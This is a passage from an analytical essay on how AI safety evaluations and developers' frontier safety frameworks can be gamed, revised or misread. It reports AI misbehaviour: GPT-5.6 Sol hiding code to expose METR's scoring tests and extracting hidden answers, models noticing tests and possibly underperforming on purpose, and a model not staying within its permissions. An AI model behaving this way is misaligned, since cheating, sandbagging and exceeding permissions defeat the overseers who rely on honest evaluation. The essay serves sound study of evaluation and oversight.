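That is a fair point when the versions really differ. If all 27 were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, chance alone would put the highest-scoring one about 13 points above its true rating, which corresponds to winning roughly 52 percent of votes against an equal opponent instead of 50. New votes after the release would shrink the error. So luck should not help a clearly inferior model much, though 13 points can change the order at the top of a close ranking.

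A bigger problem arose when the tested version was not the one people could download. Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, and it reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. When LMArena added the version Meta had released, it came in around 32nd. LMArena changed its policy and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

xAI's results for Grok 4.20 are from the final deployed version unless otherwise stated, which prevents a swap of this kind. It also tests its models throughout training, as a careful developer should, so it could in principle choose which version to deploy by its MASK score. There is no evidence that it did.

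### Tests that mark answers wrongly

The benchmark itself can be faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, models write fixes for 500 real programming problems, and automated tests check whether the fixes work. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on its audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5 percent, the tests required code details that the problem description didn't mention, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features nobody had requested.

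That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A programmer who fixed all 500 problems correctly could therefore score as low as 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and their solutions during training. A model that has memorized the original fix can use the exact function name that a faulty test requires. With a pass mark of 90 percent, a model that had seen the solutions might pass while one that had not might fail.

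Programming errors are fairly easy to establish, because an auditor can run the code and read the tests, but a safety benchmark often depends on another model's judgement of whether an answer was dishonest or harmful. For Grok 4.5, xAI changed the grading of MASK so that a response no longer counted as a lie if the model was obviously and knowingly playing a role. This is reasonable, since an actor who plays a liar deceives nobody. But xAI gave no result for Grok 4.5 under the old grading, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall from 27 percent to 0.67 percent came from a more honest model and how much from the new rules.

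The 27 percent for Grok 4.20 has a similar problem. xAI tested the model on a modified version of MASK that it did not describe, then compared the result with 43 percent for Grok 4, the same figure it had published for the original test. Either Grok 4 scored the same on both versions, or xAI compared results from two different tests.

xAI has also found mistakes in its own safety results. In November 2025, xAI disclosed that earlier model cards had reported results for refusals in English only, even though the test included six languages. It had reported that Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast answered almost none of the harmful requests. Once it tested all the languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7 percent with reasoning and 5 percent without. These are different models, so the error may not explain the whole difference. In August 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) included a corrected MASK result five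 days after the card first appeared. With a pass mark in force, a correction like that could turn a pass into a failure after people had started using the model.

### Risks that benchmarks don't cover

An accurate and uncontaminated benchmark can still miss the danger a law is meant to address. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, lists model characteristics to consider when assessing systemic risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted these into 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias. They checked a language model's judgement against questions classified by human experts, then used the model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the list.

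On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or state false things as fact, and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. The other 20 items on the list accounted for about 7 percent. None of the six benchmarks had questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

The choice of benchmarks explains some of this. Prandi and colleagues mostly chose tests of general knowledge and reasoning, partly because large developers report them often. They left out specialised tests of virology and hacking skills, which xAI and other companies use, so tests may exist for risks that look neglected in the count. A large number of questions also doesn't mean that a benchmark measures hallucination well, since a simple factual question might count towards the total.

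The result shows that if a regulator based a threshold on popular benchmarks because they were already available, a developer could meet it almost entirely by making its model more accurate and consistent, which customers want anyway. The developer could do this without ever testing whether the model could escape supervision.

### How large the effects are

Most of the precise measurements come from capability tests where nobody's permission to deploy a model was at stake.

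| Way to a better score | Measured effect | Where it was measured |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Correlation of about 0.8 with two safety benchmarks | Safety benchmarks, no gate |
| Training on reworded test questions | Gain of about 31 points | Deliberate experiment on a capability test |
| Ordinary contamination | Up to 8 percent | Capability test |
| An instruction to be truthful | Dishonesty down by 26 points with reasoning, 9 without | MASK, while xAI used it as a gate |
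| Submitting several versions | 17 points between identical copies | Capability leaderboard |
| Faulty marking | At least 16 percent of questions affected | Capability test |

The effects use different units and come from different models, so their sum would be meaningless. The 17 rating points, for example, correspond to about 2.4 percentage points in a direct vote. No one has measured how much developers game a safety benchmark when a release depends on it. xAI's gate is the closest case, but it lasted less than a year, with six published results from four models on the original test.

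Which of these methods would be enough depends on how far the model is from the threshold. A model with a dishonesty rate of 51 percent could pass a 50 percent limit with a little luck. Grok Code Fast 1 was 22 percentage points over that limit. That is too large a gap for luck to close, and the arithmetic tests suggest it is also too large for ordinary contamination. A truthfulness instruction or deliberate training on the questions might have closed it. xAI released the model with a published score over the limit.

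## Scoring below a dangerous-capability limit

A developer may be able to score below a dangerous-capability limit just through weak elicitation, meaning tests that don't bring out everything the model can do. To meet its honesty limit, by contrast, xAI had to get its models to lie less, or at least appear to lie less.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers can get a model to do and what a more determined user could. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual ways to narrow it. Testers can write prompts that break a task into steps, give the model a command line or internet access, take the best of several answers, or have copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty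 times would have.

A low score is a lower bound on what the model can do, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, likewise argues that a capability claim applies only to the configuration tested if it omits how the testers elicited the capability.

How much a clean result proves depends on how likely the testers were to find the capability if the model had it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can carry out some attack, and the testers see no sign that it can. If their procedure would have caught the ability 90 percent of the time, and never raises false alarms, the chance drops to about 9 percent. If it would have caught the ability only 20 percent of the time, the chance drops only to about 44 percent.

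Testers rarely know how often their procedure detects a capability that a model has. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes measuring this rate with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If the procedure misses the capability in the reference model, a clean result on a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

### How a developer can widen the gap

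An AI agent uses tokens as it works, and testers usually cap the number to save money. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular raised the cap on their hacking tests. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million.

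AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points. In its example, that would be about 5.4 points, which puts the model at 17.5 percent with 10 million tokens. If the limit were 20 percent, a developer that stopped testing at 10 million tokens would pass, even though the same model would fail at 50 million. The average run at the higher budget cost AISI about $10, which a criminal could easily afford, but a tester paying for hundreds of runs might choose a smaller budget.

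A cap also cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators often summarise such results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, at which a model succeeds at a given rate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lifted the best models' 80 percent horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

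How much extra tokens help depends on the task. Every model AISI tested on a set of healthcare questions stopped improving within its usual budget. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks, it saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens. But for hacking, where the agent can check whether an attack worked, AISI found gains of up to 59 percent between 10 and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off and no particular skill needed from the person running the model.

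The number of attempts also matters. A model with a low average success rate may still break into a system eventually if an attacker keeps trying, just as it may eventually pass the test if its developer keeps retesting it.

Developers also decide which version outsiders test. Companies train released models to refuse dangerous requests, and on a capability test a refusal looks just like an inability. But refusals won't stop someone who steals the model or finds a way around them. For this reason, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards prevent testers who have only the public product from reliably measuring its full abilities.

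### One model, two harnesses

The harness, the software around the model during a test, can matter more than any of this. The clearest figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, and nobody's permission to release a model depends on it.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's staff read the records of play and found that the test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, as it does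 in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model's output fell to a sixth of what it had been.

GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5 to 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, depending on the setting for extra reasoning. On the Provider Adapter harness, which has the two features OpenAI had asked for, its best score was 99.9 percent, and it still got 96.7 percent with extra reasoning switched off.

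ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, since it treats every company's model alike. But a regulator who wants to know what a determined user could do with the model needs the higher score. Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though the two models were tested with different harnesses.

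OpenAI investigated because the low score was embarrassing. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a hacking test with a limit of 10 percent, the model's score of 7.8 percent would have been low enough to pass, and the company would have had little reason to read the logs.

A developer's own harness doesn't always get the best performance from its model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on METR's harness and, by a rougher estimate, less than an hour on OpenAI's Codex harness. The only safe approach is to try several harnesses and use the best result.

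### An imagined 24-hour limit

After a model finishes its tasks, evaluators still have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon on software tasks (METR, 2026). On METR's usual harness, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

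METR normally marks cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but this estimate was extremely uncertain, and the exclusion removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

Suppose a law banned the release of any model with a 50 percent horizon above 24 hours. The figure is invented but not absurd, because METR wrote in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that a horizon of 20 hours would still be below what it thinks a model needs to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying.

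| How cheating counts | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval | Verdict from the estimate | Verdict if the whole interval must be below 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass | Fail |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail | Fail |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fail | Fail |

A developer that could choose the scoring rule would count cheating as failure, and could defend that as standard practice. The rule is reasonable for measuring honest work, but it lowers the score whenever the model takes a forbidden shortcut on a task it could have done properly. It also gives no credit for finding and exploiting a flaw in the test, which is worrying if the law is supposed to catch models that can hack. Counting every cheat as success can overstate the model's ability, because copying the answer to a week-long task doesn't show that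 the model could do a week's work.

The last column follows a rule in METR's (2024) example testing protocol. If a developer needs to be 95 percent confident that a model is below a threshold, and the interval includes the threshold, the developer should run more tests or treat the model as above it. Under this rule, the verdict here is the same however cheating is scored. But the rule is strict, because even with cheating marked as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass only if the limit were above 40 hours. Repeating the same tasks might not narrow the interval much, since METR says a good part of its uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set.

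How cheating was scored had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting its cheating as success raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which did not change METR's conclusion. Because the scoring rule determined the result for another model, a regulator would have to set the rule before the test.

METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR couldn't settle the question with its own measurement, so it based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

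### Little time, and models that notice

Outside testers have to work quickly. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. They argue that limited access, information and time can lead evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

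The code is more specific about time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen, quotes it as treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The list reports that AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the experiments would have taken too long. An AI model did the research for the list and its compiler only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also finds that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, and that the developer decides how much access they get.

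Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. A tester might run 100 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and AISI's budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt used its full budget, finishing in five days would take about 58,000 tokens a second, continuously. A tester who can't get that rate has to reduce the tasks, the attempts or the budget, and any of these cuts can make the test miss something the model can do.

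This can happen without the developer intending it, since it may just be in a hurry to release the model. Testers who find their access inadequate have little leverage. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but that the public shouldn't rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

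Evaluators sometimes get much better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. That was a pilot, and the companies volunteered for it.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Chan told Axios that this leaves evaluators trying to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave elsewhere. This awareness also weakens the positive control, because if the new model notices the test and the reference model doesn't, the procedure will seem better at finding the ability than it is. A model might also deliberately underperform, and testers who saw only the score would mistake this for inability.

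METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection.

### Developers that said a threshold had been reached

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk, partly because studies of real weapons development are rare and legally difficult. METR has found that AI agents generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier settings. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine. Even if a score is a lower bound on what a model can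 do in a test, it can overstate the harm the model could do in the real world.

Developers sometimes choose the less favourable reading when results are uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer rule this out.

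OpenAI has done the same for hacking. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached its "High" level, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the top level, "Critical", and it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had.

Developers who only wanted low scores would not have made these declarations, because testing a little less would have given them an excuse to say nothing. Caution is the obvious explanation, and the declarations did have drawbacks for developers. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its tighter controls, and Astra's public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

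Fear of liability could produce the same behaviour. A company that had tested carelessly would look bad in court after an attack, particularly in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Anthropic made its decision before that law passed, so the law can't explain it, but ordinary negligence law might have influenced the company.

Publicity is another possible motive, because announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises it to firms that need to defend their networks. This motive seems weaker for biological weapons, where the dangerous skill has few legitimate buyers, although the announcement still suggests that the model is very capable. All three motives may have played a part, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

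Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the day it announced the safeguards, and OpenAI began to release Astra two days after calling it Critical. Crossing the threshold led to extra safeguards, restrictions and some delay, but the developers could still release their models. A developer that faced a ban would have a much stronger reason to stop testing early. Declarations also cover only the cases that developers chose to report. If weak testing let another model pass, the published record would contain only a low score.

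### Making developers defend a low score

Under most frameworks, a developer gains from not knowing what its model can do. To reverse this, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe because it scored low on a dangerous-capability test, and to justify each assumption to outside experts. If a developer can't justify them, development should stop, as it would if the test had found an unacceptable danger.

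For existing models, they list three assumptions: the evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm; the test tasks are easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails them could not succeed at it by some other route; and the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. A developer making claims about its next model has to defend several more, such as that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

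Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the elicitation assumption for human misuse. Developers could give evaluators a version of the model without safety training and let them train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. If evaluators with those advantages can't get the model to help with an attack, criminals without them probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumption for harm that a model might do on its own, because evaluators would have to get close to the limit of the model's abilities.

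Taken literally, their proposal would therefore stop work on any high-risk model that might act autonomously, however well it did in testing. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about such systems, and they may think this is the right outcome. A government that disagrees could adopt the disclosure and review without the automatic halt, but the developer would then lose less by giving a poor justification.

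METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came close to this milder version. It listed five assumptions behind its assessment and the assurances OpenAI gave for each. For example, OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically and had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. METR assumed these statements were true without checking them. The list is still useful because it puts OpenAI on record. If someone later finds that OpenAI held back a better harness, the false statement will be easy to identify.

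Reviewers would also need a standard for "adequate" elicitation, or developers could satisfy them with vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 75 percent on this point for promising to use fine-tuning, tools and several cooperating agents. It called for more detail on how much computing power the fine-tuning would use and the resources the developer assumed an attacker would have.

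A more practical question, from METR's 2024 protocol, is whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. Changing two settings was enough to do this for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. When a developer reports a low hacking score, a reviewer could give a second team a few weeks to try to raise it.

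## Thresholds that developers set and revise themselves

If a second team shows that a model can do more than its developer reported, the consequences depend on rules that the developer wrote and can usually rewrite. A developer facing an awkward result can move the threshold, or keep it and weaken the requirements for models that cross it.

In 2023, METR introduced the idea of what are now called frontier safety frameworks. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. In a framework, a developer describes a capability that would make a model much more dangerous and tests its models for it. The developer promises to add certain safeguards before it releases a model with that capability, and sometimes before it continues development. If the developer can't provide the safeguards, it is supposed to stop.

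Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for models that could give people with basic training significant help with biological weapons. This threshold led to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic promises to protect such a model against theft, use filters to block dangerous answers, and continually test those filters by trying to break them. The threshold is described in words, so someone has to judge whether test results amount to "significant" help.

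### Who decides, and what a rival's conduct permits

| Framework | Who decides on release | Who can revise it | What a rival's conduct permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | The board, after consulting a trust | Anthropic can go ahead without the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | OpenAI | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
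| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Internal governance bodies | Google DeepMind | In the February 2025 version, adoption could depend on what other developers did |

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to overcome the trust in a fight over delaying a model. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so such a delay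 could now hurt its share price.

Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case themselves, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety.

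In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

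California's SB 53 could in principle make such promises harder to escape, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But Gallagher reports that Anthropic met the law's requirements with a separate document that has risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while its more detailed policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises and campaigns for stricter rules. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for legal purposes, though it still calls its original one the foundation of its approach.

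### How Anthropic's pledge to pause disappeared

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could still deploy a model above a threshold only after implementing the required safeguards and checking that the model didn't need stronger ones.

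Version 3.0 replaced this on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover.

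Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments by itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

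Karnofsky's account fits the cost model. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the threat of one encourages both gaming and real effort to avoid it. Without that threat, Anthropic has less reason to test weakly or interpret results generously, but also less reason to finish its safeguards in time. The change probably made its reports more honest but its threshold less useful as a gate.

### Other changes to the rules

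| Date | Old rule | New rule | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Full assessment after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | Short intervals led to rushed tests |
| October 2024, Anthropic | A sixfold buffer between the model tested and the danger level | Informal estimates of future progress | Nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence |
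| April 2025, OpenAI | No release above "medium" risk | Release of a "high" capability model with sufficient safeguards | Sharper focus and clearer guidance |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Persuasion is no longer tracked | It didn't fit the definition of severe harm |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Top security level excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Theft by employees adds little to the risks in question |

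Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer ruled out releasing models above medium risk, and that it would consider releasing a "critical" model if a rival had already released something similar. The second change is more important, because the old medium-risk limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could therefore already have released a dangerous model if it had judged the safeguards good enough.

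OpenAI removed its persuasion threshold completely, saying it would handle political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

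Some revisions made a framework stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

### A threshold of two

The research threshold soon became the most contested. In the current version, Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also counts as crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial cause.

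"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. If more compute and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain per year, together they bring a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate makes the gain in one year 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

Anthropic changed the threshold's wording twice in 2026. The February text referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained on its policy page that it meant progress in the models themselves (Anthropic, 2026, list of revisions). In July it ruled out another reading, under which steady progress would meet the threshold if it would have been much slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend might just continue, whereas the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

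The July wording took effect on the 8th, a week before the date covered by Anthropic's next risk report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR saw both versions and calculated that figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers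 involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a separate METR estimate, using data up to October, that put the speed-up at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, Anthropic would have had to gather more evidence or treat the threshold as crossed if it had followed the rule in METR's 2024 example protocol.

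On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found the statement in an amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale and found no separate announcement. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which may explain why Anthropic disclosed it there. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its latest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's expected progress.

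The declaration counts against the suspicion that Anthropic reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it, but crossing it no longer stops anything automatically. Anthropic's plans at this point include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It must also get an outside review if its public risk report leaves out important information.

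Another of the plans is for Anthropic to be better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the participants in its bug-bounty programme, who earn rewards for doing so. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026, with a deadline of January 2027. It designed the comparison, judged the result and declared the goal complete in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The result may well be right, but Anthropic was assessing itself against its own target.

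### Deep Think and disputes over wording

A developer may not need to revise a rule if it can interpret it favourably. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons at length. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

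Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. In a second reply, Google said that it had run further safety tests and that these showed the model was safe to release. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

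Her inference is reasonable, but the timing doesn't prove it. Extra reasoning can raise a score a lot without a new underlying model, and ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test for dangerous skills. Even so, Google's first answer was weak, because a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in performance whichever model produced it. The earlier tests also could not have measured what the update added. If the second answer is correct, Google may have kept its promise to test, but nobody outside the company could check the results.

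A similar argument followed OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. Critics argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It conceded that it had no robust test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the text was clear, but no independent body could settle the question before release.

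### Models and training runs held back

Developers sometimes hold products back. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Shelving a finished flagship model is expensive, and a company that cared only about releasing products could have called the results inconclusive.

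OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI cited the attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as one reason to strengthen its safeguards. Another embarrassment would have hurt the company. By late November it had released Astra 6.2, according to *AI #196*, also on thezvi. The timing is consistent with engineers having fixed the fault, but also with the company having waited for public attention to fade.

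The reported fault concerns whether the model obeys limits rather than what it can do, so it also doesn't match any of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's managers apparently stopped the release because the results worried them. That is reassuring about the managers, but it is little evidence that a written threshold would stop a release when they were less worried.

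Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributed the delay to a higher safety standard rather than any incident. He considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

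Outsiders can't check the original schedule, so they have to take the length of the delay on trust. The transfer of staff is more convincing because it uses scarce engineers and more than 100 people would know if it hadn't happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also calls for legislation that would bind Anthropic's competitors too, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

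### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

Anthropic narrowed its top security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The timing alone doesn't show that the release prompted the change, because leading developers release models so often that a revision will usually be close to some launch. If a company releases a model every six weeks, every possible date is within three weeks of a release. Revisions can also be frequent. Anthropic revised its policy five times between late February and early July 2026.

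A better check is to apply the old and new rules to the same model. If both give the same answer, the revision made no immediate difference. If only the new rule allows the release, the developer should explain the change. For the May 2025 change, Anthropic would have to report whether its security already protected against the insiders it was about to exclude. Its changelog gives a reason for excluding them but no such comparison. xAI also gave no comparison when it changed how it graded its honesty test.

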